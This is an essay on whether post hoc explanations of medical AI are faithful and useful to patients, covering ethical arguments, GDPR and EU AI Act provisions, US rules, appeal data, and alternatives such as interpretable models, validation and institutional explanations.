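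They overstate one part of the case when they include LIME, which explains single outputs, among the methods that describe how a system works in general. But the distinction between explaining one output and describing the whole system matters to patients. In one of their examples, a patient learns that a feature is important to the model but knows she never had the test that supplies it. Either her record has a gap or the explanation doesn't fit her case, and she can't tell which from a general account.

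The method and the clinician who puts the explanation into ordinary words also each simplify it before it reaches the patient. Ploug and Holm conclude that such an explanation will rarely affect a patient's grounds for a challenge, which usually concern her own case and not the model's internal workings. This seems right for many diagnoses, but it is less convincing for the stroke patient, who could have won her appeal if she had known which input decided the score.

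### The argument from justice

Blackman and Veerapen collect several versions of the argument that justice requires explainable AI. Patients should be able to understand and appeal decisions about their care on equal terms, and if only some can get their doubts answered, the rest may reasonably complain of discrimination. The argument is strongest for scarce resources, such as intensive care beds. People who are denied them may accept the decision if the reasons are public and there is a way to revise it, but they can't assess the reasons if nobody can state them.

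One rebuttal is that patients are entitled to know which technology a clinician will use and its benefits, risks and cost, but have never had a right to know how it works. Another is that justice requires good reasons for a decision and a chance to challenge it, and that a hospital can offer both without an explainable tool. For example, it could show that a test is accurate for patients similar to the one contesting the decision and let an independent doctor review the case.

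Blackman and Veerapen add that explanations do not repair biased data, so a model with explanations can be as unfair as one without. They think many writers confuse a black box with a system that acts alone. If a clinician makes the decision, the patient can question the clinician. They conclude that the arguments rule out black boxes that decide by themselves, but not those that advise a person.

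That conclusion depends on the clinician having reasons of her own. If she examined the patient and weighed the score against her findings, her account may be all the patient needs. But in the experiments described earlier, clinicians often followed wrong outputs, and Pozzi describes doctors under pressure to follow opioid scores. If a doctor would have prescribed a drug had she not seen the score, her medical reasons alone do not explain her refusal. The patient then needs to know what determined the score, even though a human signed the decision.

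### What the law requires

| Rule | Does it ask for an explanation? | Owed to | Must it be faithful? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Yes, for automated decisions | The patient | In effect, since a 2025 ruling | Applies since 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, for some high-risk systems | The patient | Not expressly | 2 August 2026, though its practical effect is uncertain |
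| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Enough to interpret the output | The hospital or insurer | Not expressly | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| US Section 1557 rule | No | Nobody | No | Main duties from 1 May 2025 |
| FDA guidance on decision support | Yes, for software that is to avoid regulation as a device | The clinician | Not expressly | Revised January 2026 |
| California's SB 1120 | Not of the model | Nobody, though other state law entitles patients to reasons for a denial | No | 1 January 2025 |

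### Europe's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 22 allows such decisions only when a contract requires them, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. A fully automated decision can use health data only with explicit consent or for a substantial public interest, and with suitable safeguards.

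Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this included an explanation of an individual decision. Blackman and Veerapen report the objection that an explicit right to explanation appears only in the law's introductory recitals, which are not binding. They searched the literature in May 2024. A later court ruling, published days before their paper, largely settled the point.

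That ruling was the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit score. When she asked how the scoring company had reached the score, it told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court found this explanation insufficient.

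A second Austrian court, in Vienna, appointed an expert to work out what the company should disclose. The expert's list included the woman's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges of data that would have produced the same value. It also included other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the explanation was accurate, a check the court considered essential.

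According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

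The words "actually applied" come closest, of anything in these rules, to requiring that an explanation be faithful to the model. The letter about the walking test would fail that requirement, however convincing it was. A surrogate that usually matches the model could also fail if it was wrong about what decided this patient's score. The ruling doesn't set a test for faithfulness, so a court would probably need an expert to compare the explanation with the model.

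A company can't refuse to explain a decision simply by claiming a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the patient may see. The court or authority can then check the explanation, but usually only after the patient has complained.

The larger limitation for medicine is that the rules cover only "solely" automated decisions. A radiologist who reads a scan with a model's help has probably not made one. However, the Court ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, according to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox. By analogy, a patient could argue that an insurer's decisions are automated if it refuses nearly everyone below a certain score. Those cases concerned credit,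 so it remains uncertain how far courts will extend them to a doctor's use of a risk score.

Even without a right to an explanation, a patient can ask for a copy of her data under Article 15 of the GDPR. The stroke patient might then have noticed that her record still showed her living alone, but she would not have learned that this had decided her score. The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR in November 2025, separately from the changes to the AI Act that became law in July 2026.

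### Europe's AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that a person makes using a model's output, so it could help where the GDPR doesn't. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, people can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must provide the explanation, so a patient would ask the hospital, not the software company.

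But Article 86 applies only to systems listed in Annex III of the Act. In health care, these include systems for emergency triage, for deciding who is eligible for public health services, and for setting prices and assessing risk in health insurance. Most diagnostic software instead counts as high-risk because it is a medical device under Annex I, so a patient whose scan a model misread would usually have no claim under Article 86. Annex III also does not clearly cover a private insurer's refusal to pay for treatment.

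The start date is also unclear. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's guide to the July amendments, says that provisions lawmakers did not postpone began to apply on 2 August 2026. Article 86 was not on the list of postponed provisions. But the amending law, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delays until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk. It also exempts systems already on the market by then unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030. Read literally, these provisions leave few patients with a right they can use before December 2027. A hospital could also argue that it owes no explanation for an older triage system it has not changed.

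Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. It will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to medical devices and other regulated products from 2 August 2028. The provider owes this duty to the hospital, so a patient benefits only if staff understand the information and pass it on.

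Neither article says that an explanation must report what influenced the output. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that the 2025 ruling should also govern Article 86. It says both laws use the same wording, but they differ slightly, as the GDPR refers to "meaningful information" and Article 86 to "clear and meaningful explanations". Its argument from purpose is stronger, because people have a right to complain about breaches of the Act and can't use that right if the explanation conceals the breach.

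BEUC wants official guidelines that tell organisations to offer explanations without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse to explain. Unprompted explanations would help patients who don't know that a model was involved. AlgoSoc is more sceptical, arguing that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it covers only certain systems and applies only where the GDPR doesn't already provide the equivalent right.

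### The United States

The versions of US rules described here date from 2024 to January 2026. These rules change quickly, and later amendments or court rulings may have altered them.

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A rule published in May 2024 applies this to "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers paper scoring charts as well as AI. Hospitals and other covered organisations must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. They must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools.

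The rule doesn't entitle patients to an explanation, or even to know that a tool was used. The duty to identify tools also depends on what the inputs measure. It might not cover a model that uses postcode, even if postcode is a proxy for race. The general ban on discrimination would still apply to that model.

The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support explains which software counts as a medical device. Under a 2016 law, some software is exempt from device regulation if health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images or software meant for patients, so the explanation it requires is for clinicians.

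A false explanation would defeat the purpose of this exemption, because the clinician would be reviewing a basis the software had not used. But qualifying software doesn't need FDA review before sale, so the agency may never check whether the stated basis is true. Developers have a reason to provide an explanation but don't have to prove that it is faithful.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified professional must make that decision. An insurer's AI must base its result on the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not only on data about a group. State regulators can inspect the AI.

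Other California law already required insurers to give clear reasons for a denial and describe the criteria they used. Patients can then seek an independent medical review, whose result binds the insurer. They therefore have a standard to judge the denial against and a reviewer who can overturn it, neither of which a SHAP chart provides. But the reasons in the denial letter are those of the professional who made the decision. If that professional simply agreed with the model, the letter could be medically sound and still omit the model's output, which had decided the case.

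### Who appeals, and who wins?

Few patients use their existing rights to appeal. KFF, a US health policy research group, found that patients appealed fewer than 1% of the claims that insurers on the federal marketplace denied in 2023. Insurers upheld 56% of the appealed denials. In Medicare Advantage, the private version of the US programme for older and disabled people, patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of refused requests for advance approval that year, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly.

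The high success rate of appeals suggests that many more refusals would have been overturned if people had challenged them. But people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the rate doesn't show that four in five of all refusals were wrong.

KFF's figures don't show success by income, language or race. The nearest evidence is on who appeals and who is denied. In a survey published in 2024 by the Commonwealth Fund, a US health foundation, fewer than half of the people with a billing error or a coverage denial had challenged it. The most common reason people gave for not challenging it was that they didn't know they could, especially among younger people and those with low incomes. Hoagland, Yu and Horný (2024) found that US insurers denied claims for preventive care more often when patients had low incomes or were Asian, Black or Hispanic.

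This evidence suggests that a right which depends on each patient asking will least help patients who don't know they have it. None of the evidence separates out decisions made with AI, or tests whether a faithful explanation makes an appeal more likely to succeed. Language could also be a barrier, because the GDPR requires information in "clear and plain language" but doesn't require it to be in a language the patient reads.

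Organisations can bring some challenges on patients' behalf. Since 27 July 2026, EU consumer groups have been able to bring collective actions under the AI Act, as A&O Shearman notes. Public bodies that enforce equality law can also obtain documents about an AI system through the authorities that supervise it. An organisation could compare hundreds of refusal letters and notice that patients who corrected their walking tests kept losing, a pattern no single patient could see from her own letter.

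## Should hospitals keep post hoc explanations or rely on something else?

Instead of attaching post hoc explanations to a black box, a hospital could choose a model that staff can read, or test the black box thoroughly and leave it unexplained. It could also keep the explanations and add other safeguards, or ask the people behind the system to justify its results. Each option has serious defenders, but patients who are rare in the data are hard to protect under any of them.

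### Use a model that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that hospitals should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. In a passage that Hatherley and colleagues quote, she reasons that if an explanation were completely faithful to what the black box computes, "the explanation would equal the original model", and nobody would need the black box. So if a hospital does need the black box, the explanation must differ from it somewhere and be wrong wherever it differs.

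Suppose a surrogate model gives the same result as the black box for 95% of 10,000 patients. For the other 500, the surrogate's rules cannot be the reasons for the black box's output. Software could flag those patients by comparing the two outputs, but it would miss patients for whom the two models reach the same result in different ways.

Rudin's argument works best against surrogates, because they approximate the whole model. A counterfactual explanation covers much less, for example that there would have been no alert if the patient's lactate had been 1.9. Such an explanation can be entirely true even though it leaves out almost everything the model computes, but an omission can mislead a clinician as badly as a false statement.

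Rudin also denies that readable models have to be less accurate. Many models often predict about equally well on the same data, and some of them may be simple. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) gives the example of Hoadley, a credit-scoring expert who tried many ways of making the models more complex and saw no improvement. The readable models even did better than the black boxes, possibly because their faults were easier to find. In medicine, Cinà and colleagues point to a stroke model by Letham and colleagues that matched the most accurate machine learning algorithms and was as easy to read as an ordinary clinical score.

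Both examples use data in which a person can understand every input. Interpretable models are harder to build for scans and free text. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) warn in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that a rule allowing only interpretable models would force medicine to give up deep neural networks and whatever benefits they bring.

Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, also doubts that the simplest models, such as a regression or a decision tree, would match a deep network where the network does very well. Grote prefers a compromise in which developers build parts that people can interpret into a deep network, and discusses a system that assesses whether a lump on a mammogram is cancerous. Radiologists marked the edges of lumps on some of the training images, and the network learned typical examples of those edges. It compares each new lump with the examples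 and estimates the risk of cancer from the similarity. A radiologist can inspect the comparison and reject the estimate if the match is poor.

The system's AUC was roughly seven points below the radiologists' 0.91. Grote notes that it is unclear how an unrestricted network would have compared, so we don't know how much the readable design reduced accuracy. Grote also asks whether a map built into a network's last layers is more faithful than one added afterwards. In this system, the comparison does feed into the output. But the network still computes similarity in its hidden layers, and a radiologist may see two edges as similar in shape when the network matched them on brightness.

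Despite these doubts, Grote prefers a model that people understand and that works consistently across hospitals to one that performs very well in some conditions and fails badly in others. Grote admits that the case is empirical, so a black box that was more accurate and just as stable would weaken it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) extends interpretable design to language models by restricting which of the many equally accurate models training can produce.

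For some decisions, a readable model may be the right choice even if it is less accurate. Babic and colleagues imagine a system that predicts kidney damage to decide who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines. They would accept some loss of accuracy so that everyone can know the rules in advance. But this would also harm some patients, because a less accurate model will sometimes give a machine to someone who needs it less than they do.

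### Test the model and leave it unexplained

Doctors have recommended paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it relieves pain. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) use this example to show that people can trust a treatment they don't understand if they trust the trials and regulators behind it.

The philosopher Alex John London applied the same reasoning to medical AI in 2019. In Grote's summary, London argues that medicine and deep learning both produce tools that work before anyone knows why. Models learn associations rather than causes, so a causal explanation of an output will often mislead. London therefore wants hospitals to judge models as they judge drugs, preferably by randomised trials. In a passage quoted by Theunissen and Browning, he writes that when people value explanation above testing, "patients suffer, resources are wasted, and progress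 is delayed".

Medical history gives reason to be suspicious of convincing explanations. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies for decades because of a theory about how breast cancer spreads, until trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, also recommend rigorous testing and caution against requiring explanations. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, quotes their proposal to test systems across "as many diverse and distinct populations as possible" and to show that the systems don't disproportionately affect marginalised groups.

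The need to protect marginalised patients is a strong argument for measuring a model's errors in each patient group rather than relying on explanations. A model that misses disease twice as often in Black patients as in white patients may still give a sensible explanation every time. Counting the missed cases in each group would reveal the problem without any explanations. Researchers used this method to discover that X-ray models missed disease more often in Black patients and people on Medicaid.

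The comparison with drugs has a weakness, however. Grote notes that drug trial results often carry over to ordinary care if the trial included enough people from all the relevant groups. A model, by contrast, can fail at another hospital in the same city because the cameras, records or patients differ. One system for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed expert eye doctors during training, but at a hospital in Thailand the lighting was so poor that it couldn't grade many of the images. A hospital therefore needs to test a model on its own patients and equipment, and test it again when either changes.

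Medical AI has also rarely been tested to this standard. In 2021, Babic and colleagues reported that most medical AI had entered the US market on the basis of substantial equivalence to a device already on sale, usually without a clinical trial.

Cinà and colleagues argue that a hospital can both test a model and use explanations of its outputs. Trials are slow and expensive, and they often recruit unrepresentative patients. If an explanation reveals early that a model relies on something medically absurd, developers can discard the model before anyone tests it on patients. Cinà and colleagues add that medicine doesn't treat all its tools like drugs. For example, only specialists may operate a radiography machine, because the operator has to know how it can fail.

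Holm raises a more philosophical objection, using an example from Bjerring and Busch. A black box system ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. Her doctor can tell her about the side effects and the system's accuracy, but not why this treatment is more likely to succeed than the others. Holm accepts that testing may give the doctor good reason to believe the recommendation. But in modern medicine, doctors and patients are also expected to decide together, and Holm argues that the patient needs to know the reasons behind the recommendation to do that.

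The patient needs reasons, but a post hoc explanation may not provide them. She could learn how her chances differ between a small operation and a large one from trials comparing the two, but not from a list such as "tumour size, age, family history". Holm claims only that explanation methods could in principle meet the need, and adds that no prediction can settle what she should do, because that depends partly on what she values.

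### Keep explanations as one tool among several

In their 2021 paper, Babic and colleagues describe post hoc explanations as "fool's gold". Clinicians who read them get "ersatz understanding", the false impression that they know how the model works. This can make them overconfident. After a mistake, it can also mislead investigators, who may follow up the stated reason and leave the real cause uncorrected. Hatherley and colleagues, who defend the explanations, cite an experiment in which explanations containing no information produced about as much trust as real ones.

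Hatherley and colleagues accept that post hoc explanations are approximations, but argue that an approximation can still help people understand a system. Scientists often learn from simplified models. Holm's example is the ideal gas law, which helps people understand how gases behave even though it simplifies them. Similarly, an approximate explanation may help a clinician predict how a model will respond to different patients. Hatherley and colleagues call this functional understanding, and cite a study by Wang and Yin (2021) in which some explanations improved it.

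Physicists know when the gas law stops working, however, while a clinician usually has no such guide for a SHAP chart. SHAP scores can even be wrong about whether slightly increasing an input would raise or lower the output. A more direct way to gain functional understanding, suggested by Babic and colleagues, is to let users change the inputs and see the model's new output. Users then see how the model itself responds, without relying on an approximation. Doctors and prospective parents already use decision aids in much this way to discuss whether to resuscitate an extremely premature baby.

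Hatherley and colleagues also argue that explanations make clinicians more accurate, relying mainly on the 4.7-point gain among radiologists with heat maps. But DHInsights (2026) reports a newer *Nature Medicine* study in which primary care physicians and lay people judged skin lesions, and explanations sometimes did more harm than good. So explanations improve accuracy in some settings, but a hospital can't assume they will.

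Their most interesting argument is that software shouldn't be held to a higher standard than doctors, who often give reasons that don't match how they reached a diagnosis. Those reasons can be biased or inspire too much confidence, but medicine still relies on them.

Grote reports that other philosophers answer that software faults come from design choices, which people must be able to inspect in order to correct. In practice, a colleague can also question a doctor, who may notice while answering that the reason doesn't hold up, whereas a faulty explanation method repeats its mistake in every hospital that buys it. Doctors' reasons are not simply accepted either, which is why medicine has second opinions and case reviews.

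The two sides partly agree. Hatherley and colleagues don't believe that explanations solve the problem alone, and they also want training, monitoring and prompts to think before accepting an output. Babic and colleagues accept that explanations can help researchers form hypotheses or improve a system. They disagree mainly about whether clinicians should use explanations when caring for patients. Cinà and colleagues point out that the type of data matters here. A clinician can judge whether a patient's glucose level is a sensible reason for an output, but when an explanation highlights part of a scan, the clinician has to guess what in that area affected the output.

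### Ask for a justification instead

In the 2026 paper, Babic and colleagues argue that patients are usually owed a justification rather than an explanation. They illustrate the difference with John, who donates blood to find out whether he has an infectious disease, since the blood service will test for it. His wish to be tested explains why he donates, so philosophers would call it his *motivating reason*. It doesn't justify donating, because his own doctor could test him without putting anyone else at risk. A *normative reason*, by contrast, counts in favour of an action.

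Their main example is a queue of 100 patients waiting for kidneys. Fifty are Black, in their twenties and otherwise in good health, and 50 are White, in their fifties and in poor health. An algorithm puts all the White patients first. Tom, who is Black, is in position 57 and wants to know why. LIME could give him a list of inputs with their weights, but on this view he deserves a morally acceptable reason for the order, and it is hard to think of one.

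A person has to supply the reason for a decision, because a program that approximates a model does not track moral considerations. Babic and colleagues compare the task to a legal appeal, where the higher court examines whether the first judge's stated reasons are sound rather than trying to discover what went on in the judge's mind.

The idea can expose unfairness that no single explanation would show. Suppose a hospital treats the sickest flu patients first, and staff notice that it refuses Black patients four times as often as White ones. The rule may still be justified if the White patients really are sicker, but not if the hospital's measure misses sickness in Black patients. Justifying the rule therefore requires testing the measure against how sick the patients really were.

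The analogy with appeals also reveals a limit. Babic and colleagues explain that an American appeal court normally accepts the first court's findings of fact. Patients, however, often dispute the facts. Kathryn's opioid score counted her pets' prescriptions, and the stroke patient's record still showed her living alone. A hospital could justify its rule very well and still apply it to the wrong information.

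A justification may also fail to tell people what would change the result. Hatherley and colleagues give the example of a manager who rejects a proposal, citing a lack of money. The money is lacking, but the manager's real reason is that the proposal threatens their position, so finding the money would not change the answer. A patient who wants to overturn a decision needs to know what produced it, as the European court recognised when it required companies to describe the procedure "actually applied".

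Theunissen and Browning propose a more practical alternative, the *institutional explanation*, which describes how people designed and tested the system, what they assumed, and which patients it suits. They return to the model that gave patients with asthma a low risk of dying from pneumonia. Its prediction was correct because hospitals treated those patients more intensively, so more of them survived. A list of inputs would only have shown that asthma lowered the score, but a note that the model predicted deaths under usual care, including that extra treatment, would have explained why.

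They also describe a cancer patient whose doctors pressed her to have another round of chemotherapy because a system predicted it would make recurrence less likely. The doctors couldn't tell her how developers had trained the system, which cancers it was most reliable for, or when anyone had last evaluated it. With that information, she could have weighed the prediction against the misery of more treatment.

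An institutional explanation also has to stay up to date. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals adopted an algorithm from Epic to predict which patients would deteriorate, although nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning think this was defensible when doctors knew so little, but not eight months later, when the virus, the patients and the treatments had all changed.

The obvious weakness is that the institution describes itself. A company could publish a reassuring account of its efforts to avoid bias, and patients from communities that medicine has neglected would have little reason to believe it. Theunissen and Browning call for regular audits, but outsiders would need access to the system to check the results.

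### A group too small to test

Suppose a hospital tests a sepsis model on its own patients, of whom only 40 have dark skin. Ten of the 40 had sepsis, and the model caught all ten. If its true rate of detection in this group is s, the chance of catching all n cases is

sⁿ

A model that missed a quarter of cases would still catch ten out of ten about 6% of the time, so a perfect result on ten cases doesn't rule out a serious problem. Even to be reasonably sure that the model misses no more than one case in 20, the hospital would need to see it catch 59 cases in a row.

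Six similar hospitals could pool their data to get about 60 cases. But pooling assumes that the model works equally well in all six, which Grote's objection gives reason to doubt. The proposal by Ghassemi and colleagues is therefore hardest to carry out for the smallest groups, though a larger pool is still far better than ten cases.

Suppose the model uses oxygen readings from a pulse oximeter, a clip that shines light through the finger. Theunissen and Browning report that researchers tested the device in a mostly white community and that it often overestimates oxygen in people with darker skin. A patient whose true level is 88% might get a reading of 93%.

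An interpretable model might add two points for any reading below 92%, so this patient would get none. Someone who knew about the device could spot the danger in the rule before any such patient arrived, instead of waiting for enough cases to reveal it. Anyone else would see a sensible rule, so readability helps a small group only if the people reading the rules know something about its members.

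Some developers build hybrid models that use readable rules for some patients and a black box for the rest. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) examines the fairness of these hybrids and reports high accuracy when most cases go to the black box. If unusual patients rarely fit the readable rules, they could be sent to the black box most often, even though the hospital has the least evidence that it works for them.

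A faithful post hoc explanation would show that the reading of 93% had lowered the patient's score, and it could do this for a single patient, however small the patient's group. A clinician who knew the device might be inaccurate for this patient could measure the oxygen in a blood sample instead, but one who didn't would probably find the explanation reassuring. The hospital would also have too few patients from this group to check whether its explanations were faithful for them.

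Theunissen and Browning propose telling clinicians when a sample was too small and they should be more sceptical. This warning is accurate however few patients there are, but scepticism alone could lead clinicians to ignore correct alerts for these patients, who would then lose the benefit of the model. The warning should therefore recommend an action, such as taking the blood sample. On Babic and colleagues' view, the hospital would also have to justify using the model on people for whom it has so little evidence. High average accuracy would not justify this, but it might be enough to show that the hospital's current score is no better tested and misses more cases overall.

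### What to check before deployment

| Approach | What the hospital should do | Reason to delay or refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable model | Build a readable model from the same inputs, and compare both on the same patients | The black box is hardly more accurate |
| Validation | Run the model on current patients without showing staff the output, then count missed disease and false alarms in each group, with the number of cases | A group has many errors, or too few cases and no plan to protect it |
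| Post hoc explanations | Change the inputs that the explanation names and see whether the output changes as claimed; then test clinicians with and without the explanation | The explanation is often false, or clinicians accept more wrong outputs |
| Justification | Write down who benefits, who loses and why that is acceptable, and let patients correct the facts | Nobody can defend the pattern of results |
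| Institutional explanation | State what the model predicts, under what care, for which patients, and who tested it | The seller will not disclose this |

Hospitals should first compare the black box with a readable model, because if the readable model is just as accurate, they may not need the black box or its explanations. This comparison was missing for the Sepsis ImmunoScore.

For the test with clinicians, the 2026 editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* recommends keeping the model's predictions the same with and without explanations. It also recommends measuring how many errors clinicians detect, how long they take and how heavy their workload is, as well as asking for their opinions. Some test cases should be wrong outputs about patients from the groups the hospital is worried about.

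Theunissen and Browning also want the hospital to set a date for the next audit before it switches the system on. New equipment, a change in treatment or a new group of patients would be a reason to hold the audit sooner.
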